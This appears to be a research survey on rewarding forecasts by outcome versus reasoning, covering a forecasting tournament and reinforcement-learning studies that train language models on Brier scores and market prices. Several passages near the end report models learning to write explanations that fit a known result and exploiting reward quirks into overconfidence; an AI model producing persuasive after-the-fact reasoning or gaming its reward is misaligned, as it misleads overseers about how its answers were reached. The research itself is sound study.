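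Poker therefore offers a third option besides rewarding raw results and grading reasoning, which is to reward outcomes after removing some of the luck. In the earlier comparison with a biased grader, grades were a better guide than outcomes for the first 96 cases. If a correction like AIVAT's reduced the noise in outcomes by 85%, outcomes would be better from the first case. Such a correction can only remove luck from events whose odds are known, which include the cards and the program's own choices in poker but almost nothing in markets.

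## A forecasting tournament that judged accuracy, reasoning or both

Nobody can take the luck out of a political forecast as AIVAT does with a poker hand, so an employer of political forecasters has to reward accuracy with the luck included, grade the reasoning, or combine the two. Psychologists call these outcome, process and hybrid accountability. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared all three in a ten-month experiment with 1,850 forecasters.

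### The earlier case for judging the process

Most laboratory experiments before the tournament had favored process accountability. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) is the best-known review of that research, and *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) summarizes the main findings. In a 1992 experiment by Simonson and Staw, people who expected to explain how they made their decisions put less additional money into a failing project than people who expected to answer for results. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found in 1996 that process accountability also made stated probabilities better calibrated. One proposed explanation is that the stress of having to answer for bad luck may make people think more rigidly, while people who answer for their method feel safe as long as they can defend it.

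Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, applied these arguments to US intelligence agencies, which seemed to emphasize process at the time. They used a simple model in which an analyst's output is effort plus luck, and pay is a fixed salary plus a bonus proportional to output. The bonus makes pay depend partly on luck, so analysts in a noisier field should prefer a fixed salary for following procedures. Analysts could also inflate an accuracy score by predicting easy events or by claiming that they were wrong only about the timing.

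Process accountability also has problems, because analysts may follow the rules as a ritual or spend their effort impressing supervisors whose judgment is faulty. Tetlock and Mellers concluded that theory could not settle the matter and called for competitions between methods.

### Three ways of judging the same forecasts

Chang and colleagues ran their experiment in the fourth season of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services. Between August 2014 and June 2015, forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether the World Health Organization would report a case of Ebola in an EU country before June. They stated probabilities, wrote explanations, and could revise both until each question closed. About two-thirds worked in teams and the rest alone. The effects of accountability did not differ significantly between these groups.

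Everyone first took a 90-minute online course in ten guidelines. One guideline was to look up how often similar events had happened before, and another was to review past mistakes. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned people to three groups:

- The outcome group received Brier scores and an accuracy ranking. These forecasters could follow the guidelines or ignore them.
- The process group received a monthly process score. Organizers promised that bad luck on a question would not lower it.
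- The hybrid group received both, with equal weight.

The rewards were mostly scores and recognition. The study's supplement, *Supplementary Examples and Analyses*, includes a letter promising to name the best in the process group "Super Process Analysts", a counterpart to the "superforecasters" of earlier seasons.

### What went into the process score

Half of the process score, which ran from 0 to 100, was a grade for reasoning, and the other half measured activity. To design the activity half, Chang and colleagues searched three seasons of data for habits that correlated with accuracy and chose four: updating forecasts often, linking to sources, clicking on news stories, and writing many explanations that the forecaster marked as "key". Forecasters knew in general terms how this half worked but not which habits counted, which made the activity score harder to game.

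For the reasoning grade, about 11 other forecasters rated each explanation from 1 to 5, based on how much it helped with their own forecasts and how well it applied the guidelines. These raters had taken the same training as the writers and were not competing with them. They saw neither the writer's name nor the stated probability. They were still forecasting the same questions, so they graded without knowing the outcomes.

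Some raters are harsher than others, so Chang and colleagues calculated how far each rater's scores typically differed from other people's scores for the same explanations, and subtracted the difference. Averaging 11 ratings also shrinks random disagreement by a factor of about 3.3, but neither step removes a bias that the raters share.

Length may have been such a bias. Explanations from the process group scored 0.17 points higher than those from the outcome group, and the hybrid group's scored 0.14 points higher. Adjusting for length and for the number of guidelines that writers reported using reduced these differences to 0.01 and 0.05. Raters could see how long an explanation was, but not how many guidelines its writer reported using. Longer explanations may be more useful, so this does not prove that the raters were biased, but it suggests that people raised their grades largely by writing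 more. A judge model with a rubric could encourage the same behavior.

Forecasters whose explanations received higher grades tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was 0.27 in magnitude, so the grades accounted for about 7% of the variation in accuracy.

### The outcome group was the most accurate

Chang and colleagues averaged each group's forecasts every day and scored the averages on 135 questions. They used the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score, in which a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5 on a yes-or-no question. The third column below shows the probability that someone would have to assign to the correct answer every time to earn each score.

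| Group | Brier score of averaged forecasts | Equivalent probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |

The outcome and hybrid groups both did significantly better than the process group. The difference between individual forecasters was smaller. The typical process forecaster scored 0.018 worse than the typical outcome forecaster, a barely significant difference, and hybrid forecasters were about as accurate as outcome forecasters.

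An identity helps to explain why the gap was wider for the averages. On a yes-or-no question,

average individual score = score of the averaged forecast + 2 × variance of the forecasts within the group.

If individuals in two groups are almost equally accurate but one group's average forecast is clearly less accurate, that group's forecasts must lie closer together, so fewer of their errors cancel out. The process score may have led people to think alike, and it may also have made them cautious, keeping everyone nearer to 50%. The comparison is rough because the analysis of individuals gives more weight to questions that many people answered.

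Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to help at first, because guidelines protect beginners from obvious mistakes. It gave no early advantage, and the outcome group's lead grew with time. In their model of the averaged forecasts, the gap between the outcome and process groups was about 0.02 when a question opened. The gap grew by about 0.04 by the time the question closed, but by only about 0.01 between the first and last questions of the season. Most of the growth therefore came from how the groups handled a question as its deadline approached.

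The individual forecasts provide better evidence of learning from one question to the next. The gap was almost zero on the earliest questions and about 0.04 on the latest. Chang and colleagues also report that the gap grew rapidly when they measured errors without squaring them, but this is weaker evidence because that measure favors people who exaggerate.

Individual forecasters in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group all season. The hybrid group's averaged forecasts were slightly less accurate than the outcome group's as questions neared their deadlines, so the claim that hybrid accountability matched outcome accountability holds better for individual forecasts than for averaged ones.

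### More persuasive explanations

After reading an explanation, raters could change their own forecasts and credit the explanation for the change. The supplement illustrates this with a question about whether anyone would officially announce a no-fly zone over Syria. One forecaster put the chance at 15% and listed military, economic and political obstacles. A rater who had said 30% read the explanation and moved to 15%. No announcement came, so the rater's Brier score improved from 0.18 to 0.045.

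Raters updated their forecasts 10.6% of the time after viewing an explanation from the process group, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. About 85% of all updates made the rater more accurate, and the average improvement did not differ significantly between the groups.

Process accountability thus made explanations more persuasive, but the updates they prompted were no more valuable. Readers still benefited because they updated more often. If each update helped equally, an explanation from the process group helped its readers about 29% more per view (10.6/8.2 = 1.29). Some of the improvement might have come from readers taking a second look at their forecasts, which can help whatever prompts it.

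The best reward therefore depends on who uses the forecasts. A client who only needs a probability would do best with forecasters judged on accuracy alone. An organization whose analysts learn from one another might prefer to judge both accuracy and reasoning, because forecasters judged that way were nearly the most accurate and gave nearly the most persuasive explanations.

### Why rewarding good habits did not make forecasts better

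Forecasters who reported using more of the guidelines were more accurate, to about the same degree in all three groups. Yet the process group, which had the strongest reason to use the guidelines, was the least accurate.

In the supplement, each additional guideline per explanation was associated with an improvement of 0.04 standard deviations in accuracy. Among people who reported the same number of guidelines, the process group was still 0.10 standard deviations less accurate than the outcome group. Closing that gap would take about 2.5 more guidelines per explanation, and the average forecaster reported only 1.6.

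The most likely explanation is that following the guidelines was partly a sign of forecasting skill rather than a cause of it. Someone who follows the news closely will update often and have many sources to link to. Rewarding updates and links produces more of both, including from people who have learned nothing new. The activity half of the process score was especially vulnerable to this problem because its four habits had predicted accuracy in seasons when nobody earned points for them.

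Following the guidelines may also have done little to improve accuracy. Chang and colleagues included some outcome-accountable forecasters who had not taken the training, and their averaged forecasts scored 0.269, compared with 0.277 for those who had. Training had improved accuracy in earlier seasons, but if it made no difference to the averages this time, there was little reason to expect that applying it more diligently would help.

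The outcome group also received accuracy scores about three times a month, while the process group learned how questions turned out but did not see its Brier scores until the season ended. Members of the process group therefore had a less precise idea of how much overconfidence or timidity hurt their scores. Chang and colleagues also suspect that people who monitor their own thinking try new strategies less often, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

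### Why the laboratory had pointed the other way

The laboratory tasks were mostly stable and involved little chance, and people usually completed them in one session. The experimenters knew the right answers and could often specify the best method. If a method reliably leads to the right answer, rewarding the method is almost the same as rewarding the answer. Political forecasters have no such method, and those in the tournament had ten months to learn from results.

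Patil and colleagues also note that in most experiments, people under process accountability did not know what their evaluators considered good reasoning, so the safest course was to examine a problem from several sides. The tournament's process group knew the guidelines and could write to please an evaluator who was looking for them. In the laboratory, participants under process accountability were often interviewed about their thinking, which may have signaled respect, while some of those under outcome accountability were only offered a bonus.

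The benefit may also depend on the task. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* that process accountability improved judgment when people could weigh each clue separately and add up the results, but not when the clues interacted. Political questions are probably closer to the second kind of task, since the effect of a protest, for example, may depend on whether the army is loyal.

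Several of the laboratory findings have also held up poorly:

- FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat Simonson and Staw's experiment, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021. It failed, even with a stronger version of the accountability instructions.
- Schulz-Hardt and Rollwage (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse*, tested whether accountability weakens people's tendency to avoid losses. Neither process nor outcome accountability had an effect in two experiments.
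- Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, had people estimate how poisonous invented insects were. Having to explain some of their estimates only made people less confident in those estimates.
- Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, repeated de Langhe and colleagues' simple task and found an effect about half as large, with much weaker statistical support.

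Sluga nevertheless concludes that most direct comparisons favor process accountability, with some exceptions, but notes that there are almost no independent replications. Nobody seems to have repeated the tournament either.

### How far the result applies

Chang and colleagues tested only one version of process accountability, and its feedback was slow. For the first three months, the process group got sample explanations and activity scores but no grades for its own reasoning. Faster, more detailed comments might have worked better. They also tested only one hybrid, which weighted accuracy and reasoning equally, so the best weighting is unknown.

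The instructions may have had a more basic problem. The supplement's sample letter to the process group begins by telling members that they will be judged on the accuracy of their forecasts, then describes the process score. This is probably a copying error. If the organizers really sent the letter in that form, it would have blurred the difference between the groups, and the true effect could be larger.

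The process group also had a higher dropout rate. About 80% of its members stayed to the end, compared with about 85% of the outcome group. If the less committed forecasters were the ones who left, this would have favored the process group, but there is no evidence about who left.

There is weaker evidence that any of these rewards is better than none. On a separate platform, a group with no accountability scored 0.411, while an outcome group scored 0.282. Chang and colleagues warn that assignment to the no-accountability group was not random, although another passage in the paper describes random assignment between the two. The no-accountability group also received no feedback, which may explain the gap.

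The main limit on applying the tournament's findings to investing is that the tournament was well suited to learning from results. Its questions had clear answers, and the gap between the outcome and process groups was large relative to the noise. If the questions were independent, about 42 would have been enough to detect that gap at two standard errors. On a Brier score from 0 to 1, the outcome group beat a constant forecast of 50% by about 0.11, though some of that may have been easy to achieve if many of the events were unlikely. Knowing that a stock has a 52% chance of rising improves on the same 50% forecast by only 0.0004. A forecaster would learn far more slowly from daily returns, so a reasoning grade as imperfect as the tournament's might be a better guide than results for years.

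## Language models trained on how events turned out

The tournament's outcome group had ten months to learn from its scores. A language model can work through thousands of scored forecasts in a day, because developers can test it on events that have already happened. If those events took place after the model's training data ends, the data doesn't include the outcomes, so the model has to forecast them.

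### From question to reward

A typical training step works as follows.

1. The developer picks a question with a definite answer, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June 30, and sets a forecast date, such as June 1.
2. The model gets news from before that date. Some developers collect the articles themselves, and others let the model search for them.
3. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability, say 70%. It answers the same question several times, and the answers differ.
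4. A program looks up what happened and gives each answer its negative Brier score as a reward. For 70%, that is −0.09 if the bank cut rates and −0.49 if it did not.
5. The program makes the higher-scoring answers more probable.

The main danger is that the outcome leaks into the question or the news. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a search agent trained on 2,113 past questions, with three safeguards against this. The agent could not open prediction market sites, a filter dropped pages dated after the forecast date, and a second language model checked the remaining results for hints. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If a question about whether something will happen by December is already resolved in June, the answer is almost certainly yes.

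### A small model trained on Polymarket questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. They started with 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a contract's price works as a probability. They later added about 100,000 software-generated questions. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date but did not search for them.

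Turtel and colleagues trained the model on each question only once, in chronological order, so that it could not memorize the outcomes. Their best version used ReMax, a training method that subtracts a baseline from each score, and combined seven answers to each question.

They tested it on 1,265 later questions. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, after sorting the forecasts into ten groups.

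| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with GRPO, without dividing by the spread | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The same small model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |

Training closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market. The trained model beat o1 by a small margin that was only just statistically significant.

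Turtel and colleagues also simulated betting on every question. The model bought one share of "yes" if its probability was above the market price and one share of "no" if it was below, paying an extra cent for costs. It made $52 on bets costing $433, while o1 made $39.

A forecaster can profit by betting against a more accurate market if its forecasts contain information that the price doesn't reflect. Almost all of the profit came from questions that the market priced at 40–60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When the price was near 0% or 100%, betting against the market did no better than chance.

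Luck probably does not explain the whole $52 profit. If the prices were exactly right and the bets independent, the total would have a standard deviation of about $14, so the profit would be almost four standard deviations above zero. But many Polymarket questions concern the same events, which makes a large profit from luck more likely. The $13 lead over o1 could much more easily be luck. If the two models took opposite sides on a quarter of the questions, the difference between their profits would also have a standard deviation of about $14 from luck alone.

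The reward also depended on more than outcomes. Long training runs sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so Turtel and colleagues deducted points for both and for a missing explanation. Their scoring program could also add points for a good explanation, which makes the reward at least partly a hybrid.

### Training the search as well as the forecast

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained a model to search for information and forecast from it. A model that only reads what its developers collected cannot learn what to look for. Their system, AlphaBet, starts from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters. It searches a news archive, reads articles, runs calculations in Python and then gives a probability for every possible outcome. The archive excludes anything published after the forecast date.

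The training set had 1,028 Polymarket events, and AlphaBet forecast each one on three to ten dates, for a total of 3,965 forecasting tasks. Each forecast received its own negative Brier score once the outcome was known. All the events took place after the release of GLM-4.5-Air, so the original model could not have memorized them.

Ye and colleagues tested AlphaBet on events from March to May 2026, using two sets of questions called Forecast-Dojo and FutureX.

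| Forecaster | Brier score, Forecast-Dojo | Top choice correct | Brier score, FutureX | Top choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities for all outcomes | 0.771 | 22.9% | 0.680 | 30.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 | 51.3% |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 | 53.2% |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 | 57.9% |
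| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 50.0% | 0.497 | 58.9% |

These Brier scores are on a different scale from Turtel and colleagues' 0.190, so the higher numbers don't necessarily mean worse forecasts. The scores here add up the squared errors for every outcome, and many questions have more than two outcomes. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) notes that assigning equal probabilities to K outcomes gives a score of 1 − 1/K, which is 0.875 for a question with eight outcomes.

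AlphaBet still forecast less accurately than the market. On Forecast-Dojo, it typically assigned the actual outcome about two-thirds as much probability as the crowd did, up from about half before training.

Using several dates helped early forecasts most, improving the Brier score by 0.072 for those made more than 14 days ahead but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The extra dates give the model practice with different amounts of evidence. They do not average out luck, because all the forecasts of an event share one outcome. A version that carried notes from one date to the next did slightly worse, possibly because the model was not rewarded for writing notes that improved later forecasts.

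Ye and colleagues split a forecaster's avoidable error into two parts. The information gap is the loss from not finding relevant evidence. The reporting gap is the loss from stating a probability that differs from the one supported by the evidence it found.

Suppose a model finds the same articles in two equally common situations. Everything published by then would support a forecast of 80% in one and 60% in the other, so the best forecast from those articles alone is 70%. The model forecasts 85%. With probabilities written from 0 to 1, the information gap is 0.1² = 0.01 and the reporting gap is 0.15² = 0.0225. Their sum, 0.0325, is also the average squared difference between the model's 85% and the forecasts of 80% and 60%.

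To find out which gap had shrunk, Ye and colleagues took the articles that the model found before and after training and gave each set to several models that could not search. Every model did better with the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the original and trained models read the same articles, the trained one did better by 0.058 to 0.060. Roughly 80% of the improvement therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

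Some of that improvement did not depend on evidence. Without any articles, the model scored 0.801 before training and 0.765 after. Assigning every outcome the same probability scores 0.771, so the original model did worse than someone who knew nothing about the events. Much of what it learned was probably to give less extreme probabilities when it had little information.

Xu and colleagues caution that training may get credit for fixing a distortion that a simple correction afterwards could also fix. This cannot fully explain AlphaBet's improvement, because making every forecast uniformly less extreme would not change the model's top choices, and those choices were correct 8.9 percentage points more often after training.

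*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided leaks by having models forecast events that had not happened yet. Every evening, three small models searched the web and forecast up to 500 events due the next day. The system stored their answers, looked up the outcomes a day later and then updated the models. After eight days, all three had better accuracy, Brier scores and calibration. The models could consult prediction markets, so they may partly have learned to look up market prices.

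### Why luck need not mislead training

In the earlier example of a stock with a 52% chance of rising, luck slowed training but did not change the average direction of the updates. The same holds for any forecast. Suppose the true chance of an event is p, the model reports q, and the outcome y is 1 or 0. The reward −(q − y)² then differs from its long-run average by

(2q − 1)(y − p).

This is the part of the reward that comes from luck. Since y equals p on average, it averages to zero whatever the model reports.

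Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *On Training in Imagination* (2026). Noise that averages to zero adds variance to the policy gradient but doesn't change its expected value. This added variance shrinks as the model samples more answers.

The theorem assumes that each answer has its own independent noise, which is not true in forecasting. If an event with a 10% chance happens, all 16 answers to that question are scored against the same unlikely outcome, and the answer that gave the highest probability scores best. Sampling 100 answers would not help, because this kind of luck averages out only over more events.

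How many events it takes depends on the size of the error. Compare an honest report with one that is too high or too low by d. The honest report leads by d² on average, and luck gives that lead a standard deviation of 2d√(p(1 − p)). The lead reaches twice its standard error after about

16p(1 − p)/d²

independent questions. For events with a 50% chance, that is 25 questions for an error of 40 percentage points and 400 for 10 points. The questions do not have to be alike if the error is a general habit, such as exaggerating. But a habit that affects only one kind of question, such as underrating incumbents in elections, needs enough questions of that kind.

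The result also requires the scored questions to be a fair sample. In FutureWorld, Han and colleagues dropped about 36% of the questions because their outcomes were not available on schedule. Some of the events had been postponed or canceled. If most of these would have counted as "no", the remaining questions would contain too many events that happened, and the models would learn to give events too high a probability, which more training would not correct.

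### Rewarding correct answers without scoring confidence

Averaging rewards over many predictions reduces the effect of luck, but it encourages honest forecasts only if honesty earns the highest average reward. Suppose a developer gives one point for a correct call and nothing for a wrong one. If a stock has a 52% chance of rising, a model that says "up" 52% of the time is right in 50.1% of cases (0.52² + 0.48²), while a model that always says "up" is right in 52%. Training therefore pushes the model toward always saying "up", and claiming to be certain doesn't lower its score.

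In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) prefer to train directly on a proper scoring rule when the correct answers are available. This has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a calibration reward, but less noise. Direct training suits models that output a probability immediately. A forecaster that searches and reasons first usually needs reinforcement learning, because its developers don't know which searches and arguments it should have made.

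Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, tested the effect of different rewards while developing OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters. They generated about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. They chose open-ended questions partly to reduce luck, because a model that reasons badly still gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right but can rarely guess a name. More than 40% of the questions they first selected contained the answer, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse.

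The model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is correct. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct and −q² if it is wrong, so a model that always sets q to 0 scores zero.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| One point for a correct answer | Average score below zero, worse than always saying 0% |
| The score alone | Better calibrated, but about 40% of answers were "Unknown" with a probability near 0% |
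| The score plus one point for a correct answer | Highest accuracy, equally good scores, and about 4% "Unknown" |

The model answered "Unknown" so often because the score gives very little for a long shot. If an answer has a chance c of being right, reporting that chance honestly scores c² on average. A guess with a 10% chance therefore scores 0.01, hardly more than the zero for "Unknown". An extra point for a correct answer raises that average to 0.11. The extra point does not depend on the stated confidence q, so the model still does best by stating its confidence honestly. Rewarding correct answers therefore does not harm calibration here if a proper score separately covers the stated confidence.

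On 302 test questions, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size. When Ye and colleagues used OpenForecaster's training method on GLM-4.5-Air, the Brier score improved on FutureX but worsened on Forecast-Dojo, from 0.731 to 0.765. The trained model searched less than the original. It also gave a probability only for its top answer, so Ye and colleagues had to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other outcomes.

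### How dividing by the spread causes overconfidence

Even a proper score can produce overconfident forecasts if the training method changes it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec compared three methods that differ in how they process the scores:

- PPO trains a second model to predict the score and subtracts that prediction.
- RLOO subtracts the average score of the other answers to the same question.
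- GRPO subtracts the average score of the group and divides by the group's standard deviation.

The first test used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with a hidden true probability. A very simple model learned to pick a probability from 1% to 99% for each category. In the second test, a language model with 4 billion parameters predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. Both tests used the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule.

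| Method | Calibration error, artificial questions | Calibration error, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

After training with standard GRPO, the simple model output 99% for every category with a true chance above 50% and 1% for every category below it. All the methods were about equally good at picking the more likely answer, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed this overconfidence.

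To see why, suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening and the model gives a group of two answers, 60% and 65%.

| | Event happens (60%) | Event does not happen (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score favors | 65%, by 0.0375 | 60%, by 0.0625 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | 65%, by 2 | 60%, by 2 |

Without the division, the honest answer scores better on average, because 0.4 × 0.0625 is slightly more than 0.6 × 0.0375. The division makes both gaps equal, so the answer that wins more often gets the higher average reward. This removes the larger penalty for a confident miss that makes the Brier score proper. The resulting incentive is the same one two economists face when competing for a prize.

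In larger groups the division removes only part of the penalty, but it still distorts the target. Ye and colleagues derived a formula for any number of outcomes. In effect, standard GRPO trains the model toward a distorted set of probabilities, in which each outcome's weight is

true chance of the outcome ÷ standard deviation of the scores when it happens,

rescaled so that the weights add up to 100%. (The exact formula adds a tiny constant to each standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.)

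The following example, which is not from the paper, applies the formula to a yes-or-no question with a Brier reward. Suppose the true chance is p, and the model's reports cluster around r with a small standard deviation u.

- If the event happens, the scores have a standard deviation of about 2(1 − r)u.
- If it does not happen, they have a standard deviation of about 2ru.

Putting these into the formula cancels the 2 and the u, and the target becomes

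pr ÷ [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)].

With a true chance of 60% and reports near 60%, the target is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%, so training pushes the model away from the right answer. Once its reports reach 69%, the target is 77%, then 84%, then 88%. The target odds always equal the true odds times the reported odds. The true odds here are 1.5 to 1, so the target stays above the reports, and both climb toward 100%. For an event with a true chance of 40%, the target falls toward 0% in the same way.

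This calculation assumes large groups and tightly clustered reports. If the reports are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the two standard deviations are equal and there is no distortion, so the problem appears only as the model's reports converge. Ye and colleagues also warn that the division can flatten forecasts when there are more than two outcomes, or shift probability from one outcome to another. In their experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme.

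The fix is to subtract the group's average without the division. Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with standard GRPO, compared with 7.9% with the fix. Ye and colleagues trained two pairs of models, where the models in each pair differed only in whether training included the division, and compared them on Forecast-Dojo.

| Reward | Brier score with the division | Brier score without it |
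|---|---|---|
| Negative Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

About half of the difference in the first row comes from formatting. The model trained with the division gave 121 unusable answers out of 3,188, while the other gave three. Each unusable answer received the worst possible score. In the second row, both models gave about the same number of unusable answers, so nearly all of the 0.092 difference reflects better probabilities. The division had no significant effect on accuracy in either pair.

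### What a good score leaves unknown about the reasoning

All of these scores depend mainly on the final answer and its probability, but training changes everything the model writes before that answer. AlphaBet gives the same credit to every search, calculation and sentence in a forecast. Suppose one forecast reaches 80% by comparing similar past events and another reaches 80% by misreading an article. If the event happens, both get the same score, and training makes both more likely. Over many events, careful comparison should score better than misreading, but a useless habit that usually accompanies good forecasts can persist indefinitely.

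Xu and colleagues describe two ways a good score can mislead. A model may learn to state how often similar events happen and do little research on the case at hand. It may also learn to write explanations that fit a known result. If a model has already learned that a government fell, either from news in its training data or because an earlier pass rewarded that answer, it can present the fall as the natural conclusion of the evidence. The forecast then scores very well and the argument reads well, even though nobody could have been that certain at the time.

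Testing a model on later events shows whether its probabilities are accurate without help from memory, but not whether its written argument produced them. Bereket and Leskovec acknowledge that their model's well-calibrated gene predictions do not necessarily reflect rigorous reasoning about uncertainty. Ye and colleagues provide better evidence about searching, because when they exchanged articles between models, other models also made better forecasts from what AlphaBet had found. But those models did not see AlphaBet's reasoning, so the test does not show whether that reasoning was sound.

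A model can contradict itself without losing any reward. One of the models that Turtel and colleagues trained with standard GRPO ended an answer with "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". A probability of 1 leaves no room for the doubt expressed in that sentence, but the answer still received a perfect Brier score if the event happened.

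## Rewarding agreement with market prices instead of outcomes

A developer who doesn't want to wait for an outcome can reward a model for agreeing with the current price on a prediction market. If a contract trades at 60 cents, the model scores best by predicting a 60% chance. This reward is available immediately, even for events years away, and luck in how the event turns out doesn't affect it. However, it depends on the traders' judgment.

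### What outcome noise costs in an arithmetic test

Nobody knows the true chance of a real event, so it is hard to measure how much a model loses by learning from outcomes. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 instead. An answer of 60 stood for a 60% chance. Levy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on three different rewards:

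- True number: the model scored better the closer it came to 60.
- Drawn outcome: a program drew "yes" with a 60% chance, and the model scored better the closer it came to 100 after a "yes" or 0 after a "no".
- Format only: the model scored for laying out its answer correctly, whatever the number.

| Reward | Correct answers after 512 examples |
|---|---|
| True number | 75% |
| Drawn outcome | 65% |
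| Format only | 67.5% |

Of the first two runs with drawn outcomes, one ended near the true-number result and the other near the format-only result, so Levy repeated the training with more random seeds. The results had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The true-number result is four standard deviations above the drawn-outcome average, while the format-only result is only one above it. The evidence that the drawn outcomes taught the model nothing is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did harm.

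Suppose the right answer is 60% and the model sometimes says 40%. A reward based on the true number is always higher for 60%, but a reward based on a drawn outcome is higher for 40% whenever the draw is "no", which happens 40% of the time. By the earlier formula for outcome rewards, 16p(1 − p)/d², the advantage of 60% reaches twice its standard error after about 96 such problems. Telling 60% from 61% would take about 38,000. Levy counted only exact answers as correct, which made the test especially hard for a model that learned from draws, although a real forecaster loses almost nothing by saying 61% instead of 60%.

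The training method also put the drawn outcomes at a disadvantage. Levy used standard GRPO, which divides by the spread of scores and so makes outcome-trained forecasts overconfident. In an October 2026 note, Levy regrets keeping this division and says it weakens the outcome-based results.

Dividing the scores changes the size of each update, but it can change which answer is best only when the target is a drawn outcome rather than the true number. The ten-point gap therefore reflects both noise and a distorted reward, and separating their effects would require a new test without the division. The distortion might also explain why the drawn outcomes did slightly worse than a reward that ignored the answer.

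Levy also tried training on real outcomes, using resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus. The models could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, but they ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy blames noise. The division is a less obvious cause here, since it usually pushes forecasts away from 50%. But noise does not make training on outcomes impossible, because Turtel and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both improved models this way, with more questions or a larger model.

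Research on mislabeled mathematics problems seems to support Levy at first. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model on wrong answers only. Its accuracy was 8–10% lower than after training on correct answers, and about the same as after training on format alone. Earlier studies had found that wrong labels did little damage, but at least 16% of the "wrong" labels in those studies were right. When half the labels were wrong, five modified training methods, including one that drops the division, did no better than standard GRPO.

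Wrong labels differ from noisy outcomes, though. If the answer to a problem is 12 but the label is 7, repeating the problem only reinforces the mistake. Outcomes drawn at random are misleading individually, but they average out to the right probability. The mathematics results are therefore more relevant to the danger of training on biased prices than to that of training on outcomes.

### Training on 512 Polymarket prices

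Levy then trained models on the prices of the 512 Polymarket markets with the highest trading volume. The model read the question, the rules for settling it and a short AI-written news summary, and then gave a probability. With m as the market price and q as the model's probability, the reward was

m ln q + (1 − m) ln(1 − q),

which is the negative cross-entropy. It is highest when q = m. Levy capped the penalty at −5 and used the last 128 questions, which the models had not yet seen, as the test set.

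| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen 3B | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen 7B | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | not trained |

All three small models ended up closer to market prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The result for the 7B model is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.275. Four of the 512 summaries revealed the price or something close to it. Even if all four were in the test set, they could have changed the average by at most 0.16, which is less than the lead over Claude.

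These scores are less impressive next to some simple baselines. Always predicting 50% scores −0.693 whatever the prices are. The untrained models did far worse than that, and Claude did only slightly better. If the average price was 15%, always predicting 15% would score about −0.42, the same as the trained 1.5B model. A low average is plausible, because Polymarket often lists a separate contract for each candidate in a race and most candidates are unlikely to win. The models may therefore have learned mainly to give low probabilities.

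Levy notes that the larger models did no better than the smaller ones after training, and concludes that the short summaries limited all of them. Alternatively, the models may have been approaching the best possible score, which is below zero. A model that matches a price of 10% exactly scores −0.325, and one that matches a price of 50% scores −0.693. Longer summaries helped Claude much more than they helped the trained models, though, which suggests that a lack of information was part of the limit.

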